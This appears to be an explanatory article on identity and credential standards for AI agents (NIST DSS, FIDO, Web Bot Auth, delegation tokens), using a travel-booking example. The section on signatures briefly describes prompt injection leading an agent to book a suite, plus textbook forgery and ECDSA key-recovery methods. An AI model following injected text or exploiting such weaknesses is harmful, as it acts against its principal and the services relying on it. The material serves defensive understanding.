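# Identity and credential standards for AI agents: NIST DSS, FIDO, Microsoft Entra Verified ID and NIST PIV

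## What it means to identify an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as calls to other services, with limited human supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents book travel, edit code and move records between company systems, and most of these actions eventually require a login. To log in, an agent needs a credential, which is data or a device that ties an identity or a claim to something its holder can prove. The relying party is the service that checks the credential and decides whether to accept it. Most credentials now in use were designed for people or fairly predictable programs.

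Current plans for agents involve four established standards and services of different kinds. The Digital Signature Standard (DSS), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies algorithms for signing data and checking signatures. FIDO, developed by an industry alliance, specifies a sign-in protocol that most people know through passkeys. Microsoft Entra Verified ID is a commercial service, built on open specifications, that lets one organisation sign a claim about somebody and another check it. Personal Identity Verification (PIV) is a US government credential programme with rules for vetting employees and for the cards they carry. Whether each one suits agents therefore depends on different things. The DSS algorithms run the same way whether a person or an agent starts them, but PIV takes fingerprints and has no obvious way to enrol software.

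A US federal employee who has a meeting in another city might leave the travel arrangements to an AI agent. The agent signs in to the employing agency's travel system, proves to an airline that the employee is entitled to a government fare, buys the ticket, and hands the hotel search to a second agent. Each party the agent deals with needs something different. The travel office needs to know which employee the trip is for and whether that employee authorized the agent to sign in. The airline has little use for the employee's agency login, but it needs evidence of the entitlement from a source it trusts and a payment that nobody will dispute later. The second agent needs enough authority to search for rooms and presumably none over the ticket.

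### Identification, authentication and authorization

Identification singles out one party from all others. NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines defines an identifier as belonging to only one entity within a given context. Authentication checks that a party is who it claims to be. Authorization decides what an authenticated party may do. In the travel system, the staff number identifies the employee, the card authenticates them, and the agency's booking rules authorize them to book certain fares. Identity proofing, which means establishing who an applicant is before issuing a credential, must come before all three.

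These definitions are written for people. NIST acknowledges that a "subject" can be an organisation, a device or a piece of software, but in its guidelines it uses the word only for natural persons. Under NIST's definition, a claimant authenticates by proving control of an authenticator, such as a password or key, that is bound to an account, and so demonstrates that they are the account's holder. When the claimant is a person, it is usually safe to infer identity from control. But if an employee gives an agent their password, the agent controls the authenticator, and it would be wrong to conclude that the employee is at the keyboard.

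Stronger credentials use a pair of mathematically linked keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and signs data with it, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A relying party can therefore get proof of possession by asking the holder to sign fresh data, without ever receiving the private key. A bearer token, by contrast, is a secret string that works for whoever presents it. Most API keys, the strings that programs send to a service in place of a login, are bearer tokens, so anyone who finds a copy in a log file can use it.

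### Delegation and impersonation

A principal delegates by granting another party limited authority to act on its behalf. That party keeps a separate identity, and everyone understands that it is representing the principal. A party that impersonates the principal instead uses the principal's own credentials, so the relying party cannot tell the two apart within some set of rights. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the standard treatment of this distinction. It is an internet standard for exchanging one access token for another, and it extends OAuth, the common framework by which a user lets one application reach an account held at another. A delegation token typically names both the subject whose rights are being used and the actor using them.

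When an agent books a flight by impersonating an employee, the travel system's log reads "employee booked flight". With delegation, the log reads "agent booked flight for employee", so anyone investigating a booking to the wrong city can see that the agent made it.

The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation by what the relying party can see, not by how much power the agent receives. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can be narrow, short-lived or good for a single use. An employee can also delegate far too much. Handing over a password is a cruder case than the impersonation they describe, since the agent gets everything the password opens and the service gets no indication that a second party exists.

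When an agent checks fares every night under its own account, at no particular person's request, its token treats it as acting on its own behalf and identifies no person behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. AI agents are not legal entities, so without such a link there may be nobody to hold to a contract. The link need not be public. An airline, for example, might learn only that a real person stands behind a purchase, with the name available if a court asks for it.

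### Four things called the agent's identity

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four senses of non-human identity in *AI Identity*, arguing that confusing them leads people to the wrong tools. The table sets out their scheme, with the travel example added.

| Sense | Typical evidence | How long it lasts | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model card, or a hash of the weights | Until the developer retrains it | The language model that plans the trip |
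| Configured agent | Agent card, or a hash of the system prompt | A session or task | That model with the travel instructions and booking tools |
| Running process | Short-lived certificate or token for one process | Usually brief | The copy running on one server this afternoon |
| Delegated authority | Access token traceable to a principal | As long as the grant | The employee's permission to book this trip |

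Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and a system prompt is the set of standing instructions that turns a general model into, say, a travel assistant. A model card is the developer's description of a model. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the card is a disclosure with no cryptographic force, so it does not guarantee that the running model is the one it describes.

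Each of the four can change while the other three stay the same. Suppose the agent reaches its model over the network, and the vendor replaces the model with a new version. The instructions, the server process and the employee's permission are unchanged, and the travel system receives the same credential as before, although a different model now makes the choices. The next day, an administrator adds a tool for changing existing bookings, which makes it a different agent with the same model, process and permission. Then the server fails and the software restarts on another machine, with a new certificate but everything else unchanged. Finally, the employee reduces the permission from booking to searching, without any change to the software.

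The question "Is this the same agent that was here on Monday?" therefore has up to four answers, and a relying party has to know which one its check gives. A certificate for a running process is good evidence that the relying party is dealing with a trusted process, but no evidence of what the process will do next. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, the certificate authenticates the container and not the content. One configuration can also run as thousands of processes at once, each with its own certificate. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities at the level of the configured agent, where an attacker can insert instructions, steal credentials or abuse tools without changing the model.

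The categories in the table overlap. As Otsuka and colleagues concede, delegated authority is not really a separate fourth category, since a model, an agent or a process can each hold it. Chan and colleagues use the agent instance, which doesn't fit any single category. It consists of a model and its supporting software as set up for one user, with that user's history, tools and memory. Two federal employees may use the same travel agent, with the same model and instructions, but have separate instances that deserve different treatment. An instance need not match a process either, because a provider can handle requests from many instances together on the same hardware.

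What a signature identifies depends on where the private key is stored. If the key is in one server's secure hardware, a signature identifies that machine and whatever it is running. If the key is in a settings file that moves with the agent, the signature could have come from anything that has the file.

### How agents sign in today

Often nobody decides how an agent should authenticate. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how a coding agent usually starts in a developer's environment and inherits the credentials already there, such as a server login key, a GitHub access token or a cloud account profile.

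Surveys suggest that the pattern extends beyond coding, though the best-known ones are sponsored. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, ran in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity tools for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, 52% said as an application or workload identity (an account for a piece of software), 43% as a shared or generic service account, 36% as a dedicated identity of the agent's own, and 31% as a human user's identity. Another 12% did not know. The figures are shares of respondents, not of agents, and they add up to 174%, so many organisations evidently use more than one of these approaches. They do support the conclusion that agents commonly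 act through an account belonging to a colleague or another program.

In the same survey's most quoted result, Baron found that 32% of respondents could "very clearly" distinguish what agents did from what humans did, while the other 68% could not do so very clearly. The headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), omits "very" and so overstates the result. In addition, 69% agreed, most of them only somewhat, that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that triggered the agent. Unclear records seem common, but respondents did not report being completely unable to tell what agents had done.

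The figure usually cited for API keys comes from a second survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, with 285 responses from September and October 2025. The vendor Strata funded it and again helped with the questionnaire. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 44% of respondents use or plan to use static API keys for their agents, and 43% use or plan to use usernames and passwords. Strata leaves out the plans and reports that 44% "use" static keys. It also reports that 35% rely on shared service accounts, a figure that probably also includes respondents who only plan to do so.

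Measurements of the software itself centre on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is the program that offers the tools. A widely repeated set of figures covers 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% need credentials, 53% use static keys or tokens and 8.5% use OAuth. Ganesan repeats them as recently as November 2026. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) is the original source. It is a post from Astrix, which sells security for non-human accounts and released a product alongside the findings.

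Skverer's team collected 5,205 GitHub repositories, favouring popular ones, and had a language model read the README file in each, the introductory text that developers write for human readers. The team did not analyse the code. About 30% of the repositories did not hold a real server, so the percentages seem to describe roughly 3,700 servers. The 88% counted as needing credentials consists of the 53% classified as using static secrets, the 8.5% classified as using OAuth, and a further 26.4% whose README mentioned credentials of a kind the model could not identify. The method therefore failed to classify nearly a third of the servers it counted as needing credentials. Among those it did classify, static secrets outnumbered OAuth by about six to one. That gap is wide enough that static secrets probably are more common, but the method is too imprecise to justify reporting the percentages to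 a decimal place.

Skverer looked at the credentials a server uses to reach the services behind it, such as a code host or a database. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, university researchers Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what a client needs to get into the server itself. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each an MCP handshake, and kept the 7,973 that answered as live servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication, 29% relied on a static token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. A manual check of 100 servers found one false positive.

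This is the best evidence available here because it comes from the behavior of live servers rather than written accounts of them. It still overstates the danger a little. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, though one would have given any visitor more than 5,000 customer records. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a smaller test by an independent researcher, found in July 2026 that 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth, compared with just under 70% in the study by Zhou and colleagues. A server without OAuth is not necessarily open to anyone, because servers protected by a static key also count as lacking OAuth.

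### NIST's case against shared and static credentials

Two NIST identity specialists argue in the blog post *Back to the Future* that early agent deployments are bringing back habits that security staff have spent decades trying to end. The post draws on public comments on NIST's agent identity project.

They object to credential sharing because it undermines accountability. Identity systems exist partly so that an organisation can tell who did something and whether they were allowed to. When an employee and an agent use the same login, the organisation loses non-repudiation, the ability to stop someone from falsely denying a transaction. It also can't confirm a truthful denial. In the travel example, an employee who says "I never bought that ticket" may be telling the truth, but the log doesn't show whether the employee or the agent bought it. Running an agent under the user's account on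 the user's own computer causes the same problem and gives the agent access to everything the user can reach. Software can also prompt the sharing. MCP has a feature that lets a user be asked for more input during a task, and NIST warns that the request may be for a password.

A static API key does not prove identity, because anyone who has it can call the service. It also usually gives access to the whole service rather than just the part a task requires. Long-lived bearer tokens can carry some limits on scope, but they too work for any holder. Agents increase the risk of both by carrying them across networks and tools, and people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that exists for ten minutes may also hold a key that works for years.

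NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It considers much of the technology for this already available to companies in OAuth and in SPIFFE, an open standard that gives running software short-lived identity documents. Identifying consumers' agents is harder. An airline, for example, doesn't control the agents its customers use, and may not notice an agent that logs in with a customer's password. FIDO's work on authenticators for agents is at an early stage, and NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until a secure method is also easy to use.

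Otsuka and colleagues reject the idea that agent identity can be built by extending systems made for humans, and want it designed from first principles. The disagreement is narrower than this suggests, because their own review rates SPIFFE and similar systems as ready for use, though only for identifying a running process, and finds OAuth adequate for a single step of delegation. They say the gaps lie in longer chains of delegation and the behaviour of the configured agent, and NIST does not claim that a better credential would establish how an agent will behave. For the employee's trip, NIST's advice would be a large improvement on a shared password. One measure it recommends, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties an access token to a private key held by the agent's software, so a thief who copies the token still cannot produce the signature needed to use it.

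## Proof that a key signed a message: the NIST Digital Signature Standard

Proof-of-possession schemes such as DPoP work only if nobody can produce an agent's signature without its private key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) specifies algorithms with that property. This current version is the fifth revision of Federal Information Processing Standard 186 and is usually called FIPS 186-5. US federal agencies must follow it when they build signature systems for sensitive unclassified information, and companies may adopt it too.

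### The approved algorithms

FIPS 186-5 approves RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA. The security of RSA (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. ECDSA and EdDSA use elliptic curves, which are sets of points with their own rule for addition. It is easy to add a point to itself a known number of times, but extremely hard to work out that number from the result. Roughly, the number is the private key and the resulting point is the public key.

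An RSA key must be at least 2,048 bits long and have exactly two prime factors, each half the key's length. Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter. A 256-bit key has a security strength of about 128 bits, so an attacker would need on the order of 2^128 operations to break it. Whoever generates a key must draw it from an approved random number generator and use it only for signatures, not to set up encryption.

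Earlier versions of the standard also approved the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA). Signers may no longer use DSA, but verifiers may still use it to check old signatures. *FIPS 186-5 & Its Impact on FIPS 140-3*, a page by the security certification firm Corsec, quotes the reasons for this change as academic analyses of DSA implementations and a lack of use by industry.

### Hashing, signing and verifying

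To sign a message with RSA or ECDSA, the signer runs it through an approved hash function such as SHA-256, which turns input of any length into a fixed-length digest. It must be infeasible to find a message that has a given digest, or two messages with the same digest. The signer then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, and sends the message and the signature together.

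The verifier gets the signer's public key, computes a new digest from the received message, and runs the verification algorithm on the digest, the signature and the key. The result is either accept or reject. NIST warns that a rejection shows only that this signature does not verify for this data under this key and format, not whether the data is correct.

EdDSA takes the whole message as input and hashes it internally. It has to read the message twice, which is inconvenient for long files, but cryptographers believe it would stay secure even if someone found two messages with the same digest. In schemes that sign only the digest, such a collision lets an attacker forge signatures.

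### A toy RSA signature

In a small example of RSA, the signer chooses the primes 61 and 53, whose product is n = 3233, and the public exponent e = 17. The signer then finds a private exponent d = 2753, which works because 17 × 2753 = 46,801 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120. The public key is the pair (3233, 17) and the private key is (3233, 2753). Because the exponents are related in this way, if a number below 3233 is raised to the power 2753 and the result is raised to the power 17, the remainder after division by 3233 is the original number.

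Suppose the travel agent's message "book the 9:15 flight" has the digest 65. Writing "mod" for the remainder, the agent's signature is

65^2753 mod 3233 = 588

and the airline checks it with the public key:

588^17 mod 3233 = 65

A pocket calculator can confirm the check. Squaring 588 leaves a remainder of 3046, and squaring three more times leaves 2639, 439 and 1974, the last of which is the remainder for 588^16. Multiplying by 588 once more leaves 65, which matches the digest. If somebody changes the message to one with digest 66, the airline still gets 65 from the signature, so the check fails.

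This key offers no security, because anyone can work out the private half. Dividing 3233 by each prime in turn finds the factor 53 on the sixteenth try, and d can then be calculated from the two factors. The modulus has 12 bits, while the standard requires 2,048, and the exponent e is too small because it must exceed 65,536. There are also only 3,233 possible digests, so different messages would soon have the same one.

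Plain RSA signatures can also be multiplied together to forge new ones, a weakness that longer keys would not fix. Someone who has seen only the signature 588 on digest 65 can square both numbers to get 3046, a valid signature on digest 992, although the key's owner never signed that digest. A forger can also pick a signature first and compute the digest it matches. For example, 2^17 leaves a remainder of 1752, so 2 is a valid signature on digest 1752. The forger would still have to find a useful message with one of those digests, but a sound scheme should not rely on that obstacle alone.

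In practice, RSA signers therefore pad the digest before applying the private key, placing it in a block that has a prescribed structure and is about as long as the modulus. Products of old signatures almost never have that structure, so a verifier that checks for it will reject them. The standard approves two padding schemes, PKCS #1 v1.5, which uses a fixed pattern, and PSS, which mixes in random data. It also sets detailed rules for how strictly the verifier must check the padding, because a careless check could accept forgeries.

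### What a valid signature proves

If the algorithm is sound, a valid signature proves that something with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. A relying party needs further premises to conclude anything more.

NIST distinguishes verification, the mathematical check of a signature, from validation, which adds assurances about the key. The verifier needs assurance of the signer's claimed identity, of the mathematical soundness of the public key (and of the curve, for ECDSA and EdDSA), and of the signer's possession of the private key at the time of signing. Without assurance of identity, NIST points out, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Without assurance of possession, someone could register another party's public key and take credit for that party's messages. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which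 a trusted authority signs a statement tying a key to its owner. FIPS 186-5 does not cover how to run certificate systems, but the PIV card depends on one.

Relying parties usually also assume that only one party holds the key, that the signer meant what the message says, and that the message is not a copy of an old one. The standard requires owners to keep their private keys secret, but a verifier cannot tell from a signature whether they have done so.

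NIST's identity guidelines reserve "subject" for natural persons, but FIPS 186-5 defines an entity as a person, organisation, device or process, so an AI agent can be a signatory without any change to the standard. However, the premises are harder for an agent to satisfy.

### One key in a thousand copies

Suppose the company that provides the travel agent runs a thousand instances with the same private key. The airline can still tell whose key it is if the certificate names the company. But if the certificate names one employee's agent, the other 999 instances are also signing in that agent's name, and the airline can't detect this from the signatures.

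The assumption that only one party holds the key is now true only of the company as a whole, and only until a copy leaks. If each of a thousand copies had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. After a leak, the company would have to replace the key everywhere at once. Secure hardware can prevent the key from being copied, but a thousand processes may still be able to use that hardware to sign messages.

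Copying can also expose an ECDSA private key. Each signature needs a new secret number k. For a digest h and private key d, the signature consists of r, which depends only on k, and s = (h + r·d)/k, where all arithmetic is modulo a public number. Instances that start from the same server snapshot could generate the same k. If two of them sign different messages with it, both signatures have the same r, and anyone who sees them can compute k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂) and then the private key d = (s₁·k − h₁)/r. EdDSA and a deterministic variant of ECDSA avoid this by deriving the secret number from the private key and the message. NIST suggests the variant for devices without a good source of random numbers, which may well include cloned servers.

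Even a single agent may not have meant what it signed. A person who signs a contract has had the chance to read it, but an agent's software often signs every outgoing request automatically. The agent may also be misled by prompt injection, which is text in material it reads that it wrongly follows as instructions. If such text on a hotel's web page causes the agent to book a suite, the signature on the booking is still valid. When a thousand instances share a key and read different pages for different employees, the signature doesn't show which instance was misled.

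A signature on "book one seat" still verifies a year later, so a valid signature doesn't show that the message is recent. Protocols deal with this by adding something new to the signed data, such as the random challenge in a passkey sign-in. A counter won't work for the thousand instances, because they don't share a count. Two employees' instances may also legitimately send identical bookings, and the airline could mistake one for a replay. Each message needs its own random identifier, known as a nonce, and the airline's servers need a shared record of the nonces they have already received.

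Giving each instance its own key would solve most of these problems. It would show which instance signed and limit the damage from a leak, but it would not stop an agent from signing something its principal did not want.

### Non-repudiation when the signer is software

NIST defines non-repudiation as assurance, which a third party can check, that data came from a specific entity that holds the private key. When the signer is a person, people tend to take this to mean that the signer cannot go back on what they signed. An agent is not a legal entity, so any dispute over a booking is between the airline and either the employee, the agency or the agent's provider.

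In such a dispute, the airline can show that the provider's key signed the booking. The airline could not have invented the booking, because it has only the public key. With an API key or any other shared secret, the airline would also know the secret and could have fabricated the record. But the signature does not disprove a claim by the provider that a thief had a copy of the key, that a web page tricked the agent, or that the employee had authorized only a search.

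The parties may also disagree about who controlled the key. A provider that generates keys for its customers' agents knows those keys and could sign as any customer. This is why NIST says the owner must be able to trust whoever generates a key pair not to pose as the owner. A contract that makes the provider answerable for everything signed with its key would probably be more useful to the airline than a stronger algorithm.

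### A signed web request

Websites have usually recognised automated visitors by their network address or by the name their software sends, which anyone can fake. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a 2024 internet specification, defines how to sign selected parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is a project to apply it to bots and AI agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, and Major works at Google.

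Under their draft, the travel agent's booking request could look like this, with the long values replaced by descriptions:

```
POST /bookings HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: trip="https://travelagent.example"
Signature-Input: trip=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="trip")
    ;created=1796428800;expires=1796428860
    ;keyid="[hash of the public key]";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: trip=:[the signature]:
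```

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | Gives the web address where the agent's provider publishes its public keys |
| `Signature-Input` | Lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, then its settings |
| `"@authority"` | Covers the host name, here airline.example, so the signature fails at any other site |
| `"signature-agent";key="trip"` | Covers the provider's address, so nobody can substitute another |
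| `created`, `expires` | Set the signature's lifetime, in seconds since the start of 1970; here it lasts one minute |
| `keyid` | Identifies the public key by its hash |
| `tag` | Marks the signature as one for Web Bot Auth |
| `Signature` | Carries the signature itself |

The airline's server fetches the provider's list of keys from a fixed location at that address and picks the one whose hash matches `keyid`. It then rebuilds the signed text from the covered parts and settings, and verifies the signature. FIPS 186-5 approves both algorithms used in the draft's test cases, RSA with PSS padding and Ed25519 (a form of EdDSA). The server can keep the keys for later requests, but it must store each key with the address it came from. If it looked keys up by hash alone, an attacker could publish a key at one address, sign with it while naming the travel company's address, and have the request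 attributed to the travel company. The company could not notice or stop this, because the airline would never check the company's list.

After a successful check, the airline knows that the holder of a key published at travelagent.example signed the covered parts. Meunier and Major state that this does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorized the request, and they leave delegation out of scope. Under their draft, a bot's provider owns the signing keys, but each automated client should have its own key pair, so a thousand instances should not share one key. For privacy, they also advise that a key represent a company or role rather than an individual, so the signature does not identify the employee.

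The signature in the example covers only what the draft requires, which is too little for a purchase because it leaves out the request's method, path and body. Anyone who obtains these headers, say from a badly protected log, could attach them to a different booking or a cancellation at the same airline until they expire. The headers work much like a bearer token for that minute, and the draft recommends only that signatures last no more than 24 hours. An agent can also sign the method and path, and can protect the body by signing a digest of it. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. An airline that sells tickets this way should require the digest and a nonce, which the draft lets a site request.

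The specification is not finished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, chartered the working group in October 2025 and planned to send the authentication specification for final review by April 2026, according to its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. The draft of 1 September 2026 was still with the working group. A personal blog post, *web-bot-auth*, reports that OpenAI already signs the requests of its browsing agent Operator and that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel check signatures.

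### The move to quantum-resistant signatures

A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key for every algorithm in FIPS 186-5, and NIST acknowledges in the standard that it does not expect them to resist such an attack. No such computer exists yet, but estimates of how large it would have to be keep falling. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that the estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key fell from a billion physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) in 2012 to 20 million in 2019, and has fallen further since.

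NIST published two replacement signature standards in August 2024. FIPS 204 specifies ML-DSA, which relies on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. FIPS 205 specifies SLH-DSA, which is more cautious because it relies only on the strength of hash functions, but its signatures are large. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, and the smallest SLH-DSA signature takes 7,856. This is a problem for an agent that signs every web request, because an SLH-DSA signature written out as text is longer than many web servers accept in a single header by default.

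FIPS 206 is meant to reduce signature size by specifying FN-DSA, a lattice scheme based on the earlier Falcon design, whose signatures are well under half the size of ML-DSA's. NIST's *FIPS 206 Status Update* (Perlner, 2025) described the draft as "basically written, awaiting approval". The draft still had not appeared when the security software company wolfSSL announced support for Falcon in *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*, which was online in September 2026. Prorock, Steele and Tschofenig (2025), in *FN-DSA for JOSE and COSE*, expected the final standard in late 2026 or early 2027. That now looks optimistic, since FIPS 204 and 205 each took about a year to get from public draft to final text.

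NIST's November 2024 draft timetable for retiring the older algorithms would deprecate 2,048-bit RSA after 2030, according to the Physics Forums article *Warning bad actors may already be in store now decrypt later mode*. The draft would disallow all RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA signatures after 2035.

The longer a signature has to last, the more urgent the change is. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, but cannot use a quantum computer built in 2035 to forge a request in 2026. Signatures that expire within a minute can therefore stay on the old algorithms until such a machine is close. Signed contracts and audit records need new algorithms sooner, because once forgery is possible, an attacker can produce backdated ones, and the genuine records lose their value as evidence.

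### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in signature schemes using ordinary computers. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures under 1,024-bit RSA keys and to factor such keys with fewer resources than before. FIPS 186-5 does not allow keys of that length, and Kovacs reports that keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure. In September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used its model Claude to adapt factoring software for graphics processors and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, this took ten days and about 30 years of processor time. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judges that conventional computers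 cannot yet break 2,048-bit keys.

Another result from September does bear on approved key sizes. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a forgery technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys. The technique also lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses, though forgery against those keys is still far from practical.

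HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, was a candidate in NIST's search for additional signature algorithms, but NIST never approved it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how a researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. The work took 60 hours and cost $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the attack reduced the effort of recovering a private key for the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. HAWK and ML-DSA both use lattices, but they rely on different lattice problems, and the attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's own structure. It therefore gives no direct reason to distrust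 FIPS 204.

On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. They have not named the algorithms, an omission Soghoian (2026) complains about in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Days earlier, Tangermann (2026) had reported rumours of a break of 2,048-bit RSA, which Germany's information security agency was examining, in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

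As of 5 December 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical break of an algorithm that FIPS 186-5, 204 or 205 approves, at an approved key size. It is unknown whether the undisclosed discoveries include one. An agent's provider can prepare for a break by making its keys easy to replace. Web Bot Auth helps because websites recognise the agent by the provider's web address. The provider can publish a new key there without introducing itself to every site again, and can eventually publish one for a quantum-resistant algorithm in the same way.

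## Sign-in bound to a site and a human gesture: FIDO

FIDO2 uses digital signatures to sign people in to websites and apps. It also requires that the signature work only at the site where the user registered, and that the user make a physical gesture, such as touching a device.

FIDO2 consists of two specifications. *Web Authentication*, or WebAuthn, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, 2026) covers the exchange between a website and the browser. W3C made Level 3 of WebAuthn a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, on 25 August 2026. The Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP) covers the exchange between the user's computer or phone and a separate authenticator, the device or software that holds the private keys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) published the current version, CTAP 2.3, in February.

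A USB security key and a phone used to sign in on a laptop both use CTAP, but a fingerprint reader built into the laptop doesn't need it. W3C defines a passkey as a credential that the authenticator can find from the site's identifier alone, so the user doesn't have to type a username.

### Registration

Suppose the federal employee adds a passkey to an airline account. The airline's server sends the browser a random challenge, an identifier for the account, the signature algorithms it accepts, and a relying party identifier (RP ID), which is a domain name such as airline.example. The browser checks that the page is allowed to use this RP ID, then passes the request to the authenticator.

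The employee touches the authenticator, enters a PIN or scans a finger. The authenticator creates a key pair for this account at this site, keeps the private key, and returns the public key with a credential ID, a long identifier for the pair. The airline stores the public key and credential ID with the account. Level 3 lets a browser create a passkey without a gesture if the user has already agreed to it.

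Every site gets a different key pair, so two sites can't recognise a common customer by comparing public keys. A thief who copies the airline's database can't use it to produce a signature.

### Sign-in

When the employee comes back to the airline's site, sign-in takes six steps:

1. The server generates a new random challenge and sends it to the browser with the RP ID.
2. The browser writes the challenge and the page's origin into a short record called the client data. The origin is the start of the page's address, here `https://www.airline.example`. The browser fills it in from the page it has loaded, and the page's own code cannot change it.
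3. The browser sends the authenticator the RP ID and a SHA-256 hash of the client data.
4. The authenticator looks for a passkey with that RP ID and asks the employee for a gesture.
5. The authenticator signs a hash of the RP ID (32 bytes), a set of yes-or-no flags (1 byte), a counter (4 bytes) and the hash of the client data (32 bytes).
6. The server checks the signature with the stored public key, and checks that the challenge, origin, RP ID, flags and counter are what it expects.

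The client data for this sign-in would look like this:

```
{"type":"webauthn.get","challenge":"[random value]",
 "origin":"https://www.airline.example","crossOrigin":false}
```

The new challenge prevents replays, and the counter is meant to expose copied authenticators. If one sign-in has a count of 41 and the next has 38, two devices may be using the same key. W3C warns that a fault or responses processed out of order can also cause this mismatch, and that it does not show which device is the copy. An authenticator may also keep the counter at zero permanently, in which case the check cannot detect a copy.

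### A look-alike airline site

An attacker sets up a copy of the airline's site at air1ine.example, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and gets the employee to visit it. The attacker then opens the real sign-in page, receives a challenge and forwards it to the fake page. This relay works well against a six-digit code from a text message, because the code is the same wherever the employee types it.

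With a passkey, the employee doesn't need to notice the digit in air1ine.example. The fake page has to specify an RP ID. If it specifies air1ine.example, the authenticator finds no passkey for that site, so it can't sign. If it specifies airline.example, the browser rejects the request, because an RP ID must be the page's own host name or a parent domain of it. The attacker could persuade the employee to register a new passkey at the fake site and sign the airline's challenge with that. But the airline would have no matching public key, and the signed data would contain the wrong RP ID and origin. The attacker couldn't correct the origin without invalidating the signature.

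A company with several domains can publish a list of related origins at its RP ID, and browsers then let those sites use the same passkeys. The fake site can't add itself to the list, because the list is on the real airline's server.

Subdomains are more of a risk, because a page at promo.airline.example may use the RP ID airline.example. Someone who takes over that subdomain can then ask for a real signature, so the airline's server should accept only the exact origins where it runs sign-in pages. The scheme also depends on the browser reporting the origin correctly, and a malicious browser could report any origin.

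### User presence and user verification

The user presence flag means that somebody, not necessarily the account holder, interacted with the authenticator, usually by touching it. The user verification flag means that the authenticator also checked a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. The site receives the flag but not the PIN or biometric data.

A site can set user verification to required, preferred or discouraged. The default, "preferred", lets a sign-in succeed without it, so a site that relies on verification has to require it. W3C also tells sites not to count verification as an extra factor the first time a passkey reports it. Otherwise a thief could steal a security key with no PIN, set one, and appear to be a verified user.

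Verification indicates to the site that the same user is back, but does not give it a "concrete identification of the user", in W3C's words. If two people have enrolled their fingerprints on one tablet, or know the same PIN, the site treats them as one user.

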